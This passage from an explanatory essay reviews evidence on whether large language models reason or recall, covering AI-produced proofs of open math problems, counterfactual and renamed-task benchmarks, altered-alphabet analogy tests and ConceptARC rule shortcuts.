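An open problem is a cleaner test in one respect, because a model has no published solution to recall. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about the answer. It could not have done this by repeating the answer expected in the literature. Bubeck also dismissed the suggestion that the proof relied on outside software to verify its steps.

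The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement and several separate checkers accepted it.

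Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model could have learned from its training data that it was probably true, but it could not have learned a finished proof there. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready.

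A model that did not recall an answer may still have reused known methods. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers saw "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" in the work of OpenAI's model on the unit distance problem, though he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof may also contain something new. In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that the proof is so long and rough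 that nobody can yet say what new ideas it contains.

It is also hard to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and according to Quanta Magazine, the result seems to have needed his expertise. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres notes that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so human guidance is a less plausible explanation for them.

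Human mathematicians reuse known methods all the time, so reuse alone doesn't show a failure to reason. Mitchell's definition requires an ability that carries over to new cases, and combining existing techniques to settle an open question is such a case. Kambhampati could still call this approximate retrieval, but the retrieved pieces would have to form a valid argument that no one had written before. That is much harder to explain by memorization than a correct answer to a school problem. It is less clear how far the ability extends. Williams raises the possibility that it does not reach much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

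## Does success survive when a task's rules or names are changed?

The altered problems in *GSM-Symbolic* still followed the ordinary rules of arithmetic. A counterfactual task changes one of the rules, such as the number base, but can be solved with the same general method. A renamed task removes the familiar words and leaves all the rules as they were. A general method should still work after either change.

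### One changed rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), gets more space in Mitchell's essay than any other study. The researchers describe a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under conditions *w*:

f_w(x) = y

For addition, *x* is a sum such as 27 + 62, and *w* includes the number base. In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. The test changes *w* but keeps the procedure of adding each column and carrying. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well in both bases if the two versions are equally hard.

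A model might also fail because it misinterpreted the change, so the researchers added a simpler comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, which tests whether the model carries at the right point.

Mitchell's own example comes from programming. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so if the list L contains "orange", "banana" and "apple", L[0] is "orange" and L[1] is "banana". Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is identical except that it counts from one, so L[1] is "orange". The comprehension check used very simple programs, such as one that prints item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

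The table gives some of GPT-4's scores. In the chess task, the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal, first on a normal board and then with the knights and bishops swapped. In the map task, it had to give the coordinates of three objects from their compass directions. The changed version rotated the compass by 180 degrees.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check (changed rule) |
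|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 10 and base 9 | 100% | 23.4% | 90.0% |
| The same, with step-by-step prompting | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running programs, step by step | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Chess openings, step by step | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Map, step by step | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so almost none of GPT-4's skill at ordinary chess carried over. On the map task, GPT-4 always gave the new compass directions correctly when asked for them, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 problems. Google's PaLM-2 did so in 91, so an LLM of the time could do the changed task. Mitchell slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary Python, calling it very high when it was 73.5% at best.

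When the prompt included 16 solved sums, GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 addition rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that additional examples were helping less and less. But the improvement matters at least as much, because 16 examples could not have supplied the answers to the more than 5,000 possible two-digit sums in base 9. GPT-4 must have followed something close to a general procedure. It may have already had one or picked it up from the prompt, and Mitchell's definition of reasoning allows for both.

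The researchers also concede that the two versions of a task may not be equally hard. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. To name a note from a melody in an unusual key, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it. Such differences would exaggerate the role of memorization, though a few extra digits seem unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy from 98.2% to 38.6%. Other problems would understate that role. In the logic task, for example, a model could swap an unfamiliar word for the usual one and then reuse a memorized solution.

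These scores all come from 2023 models. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer models by changing facts instead of rules. They altered a football database, for instance by giving players different citizenships and countries different capitals, and counted an answer as right only if it followed the database. GPT-5.4-Mini was always right when a question required looking up a single entry, whether the facts were true or altered. On the hardest questions, which required combining several tables and often putting events in order, its accuracy fell from 77.0% with true facts to 58.1% with altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell less, from 94.6% to 89.2%. Both are among their developers' smaller models, and Wang and Liu did not ask them to reason step by step, so the strongest models might do better. But the results suggest that familiar knowledge can still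 interfere when a problem takes many steps.

### Planning with meaningless names

Results across generations of models are clearer for renamed planning problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with three to five blocks in the Blocks World test by Kambhampati's group. It solved one when the researchers replaced names with misleading words, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "feast" for "unstack", and none when they used random strings.

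In another experiment, a program reported the errors in GPT-4's failed plans, and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. It repaired 41 of 50 failed plans for ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 for problems with misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's occasional successes probably came from pattern matching.

That conclusion no longer fits the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) tested models on 360 newly generated, much harder problems from eight kinds of planning task, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no access to other software, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

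| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Replacing the names with random ones eliminated all of GPT-4.1's successes, about a quarter of GPT-5's, and less than 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved almost as many problems as the planning program, though it used far more computation.

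A model might still recognize a familiar type of problem under its new names. Corrêa and colleagues found that, in its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight types, including block stacking and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never identified the other four. With the new names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four. This makes recognition a weak explanation for its success, because one would expect a larger loss on the types it did not recognize. The model could, however, have recognized a type without mentioning it.

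*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) still found a large gap when it gradually replaced the names in 40 block-stacking problems with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The study tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024 without the training that defines reasoning models. It therefore confirms that names affect such a model's performance but doesn't conflict with the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

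By the standard of the test Kambhampati's group used against GPT-4, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are good evidence that it plans mostly from a problem's structure. Unlike ordinary planning software, though, it still does slightly better with familiar names.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

Mitchell also mentions tests of analogy, which she includes in her definition of reasoning. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 did about as well as people on a range of analogy problems. They credited it with "a very general capacity" to find and extend patterns. One kind of problem shows a string of letters changing, such as *abcd* to *abce*, and asks for the same change to another string, such as *ijkl*. The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

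Such puzzles appear on many web pages, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet. Their alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r, q, a. If *xylk* changes to *xylw*, then *tnjr* should change to *tnjq*, because q now follows r. In other problems, the last letter moves two places, making the answer *tnja*. With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 university students did about as well as before. GPT-3 held up on the other two types, which required removing a repeated letter or putting letters in order.

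Martha Lewis and Mitchell reached a similar result in 2024 when they compared GPT models with people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Mitchell's group, summarizes their finding that changes with no effect on people's performance did affect the models'.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' problem was counting. Finding the letter two places after r in a shuffled alphabet requires working out positions in a list, which LLMs were known to do badly. Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code to find the letters' positions, without being told to, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable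 from people's. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The two types of problem on which GPT-3's performance had held up fit this explanation fairly well, since neither requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

However, the comparison is flawed because ordinary GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. Either way, GPT-4 solved problems in an alphabet it was unlikely to have seen, and it usually explained the rule correctly. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

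Webb and colleagues concede that people don't need to write a program to count letters. But Mitchell's conclusion was about whether models have general abilities even with external aids, and running code is one. By that standard, the result is evidence for analogical reasoning. It also supports part of the criticism, because without code the model could not reliably apply that ability to a simple change of alphabet.

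### Do people depend on familiar content as much?

Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues argued in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that content influences how people and LLMs reason in similar ways. If so, a drop in performance on unfamiliar tasks would not by itself show that LLMs fail to reason.

In their logic task, Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense without changing whether the conclusions followed from them. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. All four models they tested were also more likely to be right when more of the premises were true in the real world. A modest effect of this kind looks much like what psychologists find in people.

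The objection is less convincing for the larger drops. It works only if people's accuracy falls by a similar amount on the same change, and on the shuffled alphabets it did not. For other tasks, the human evidence is incomplete. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people an ordinary Blocks World problem, and 39 solved it, but a fair comparison would also need people's results with misleading names. Many of them might have struggled if "attack" meant "pick up". Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse on changed tasks under time pressure but could adapt if they had enough time, though they did not test this.

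Hodel and West point out that adults would probably do better than children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. Whether a model scores below people or matches them, the comparison alone does not settle whether it has the ability.

Mitchell points out that people can reason abstractly when they have time and incentive. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the planning problems had random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved nearly as many. If people who take longer over unfamiliar material still count as reasoning, a model that does so should too.

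### Right answers from the wrong rules

A model can also give a right answer by using a rule the test's designers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and belong to the same family as ARC, a benchmark François Chollet introduced in 2019.

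The researchers asked three reasoning models for the new grid and the rule in words, and compared them with people from an earlier study. When the models received the grids as numbers and could run code, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of 480 test grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people, who saw pictures.

However, the models sometimes stated a rule other than the intended one even when their answer was correct. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row, and the colors are represented by arbitrary numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to sort the numbers that occurred least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

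The comparison with people is less exact than it looks from these numbers. The earlier study did not collect people's rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People given numbers instead of pictures might also have used some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that others had taken high scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results are a good argument against that inference.

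Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often identified the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

The whole analysis relies on the models' descriptions of their own rules. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. That makes the descriptions more credible, but a model can state a rule that fits its answer without having used it, which is the problem of faithfulness again. The researchers also ran a subset of puzzles three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

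*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the same researchers, depends less on self-description. It uses 1,600 new puzzles and tests each rule on ten grids instead of a few. A model that has found the general rule should get all ten right. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right overall and at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. In most puzzles, it either had a rule that worked only some of the time or applied the right one inconsistently. The researchers tested only openly available models, so the leading closed ones may be more consistent.

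Mondorf and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity as it read the puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and layouts were quite different. Two puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This suggests the network represents some operations abstractly, but the researchers have not yet shown that it uses those representations to find its answers.
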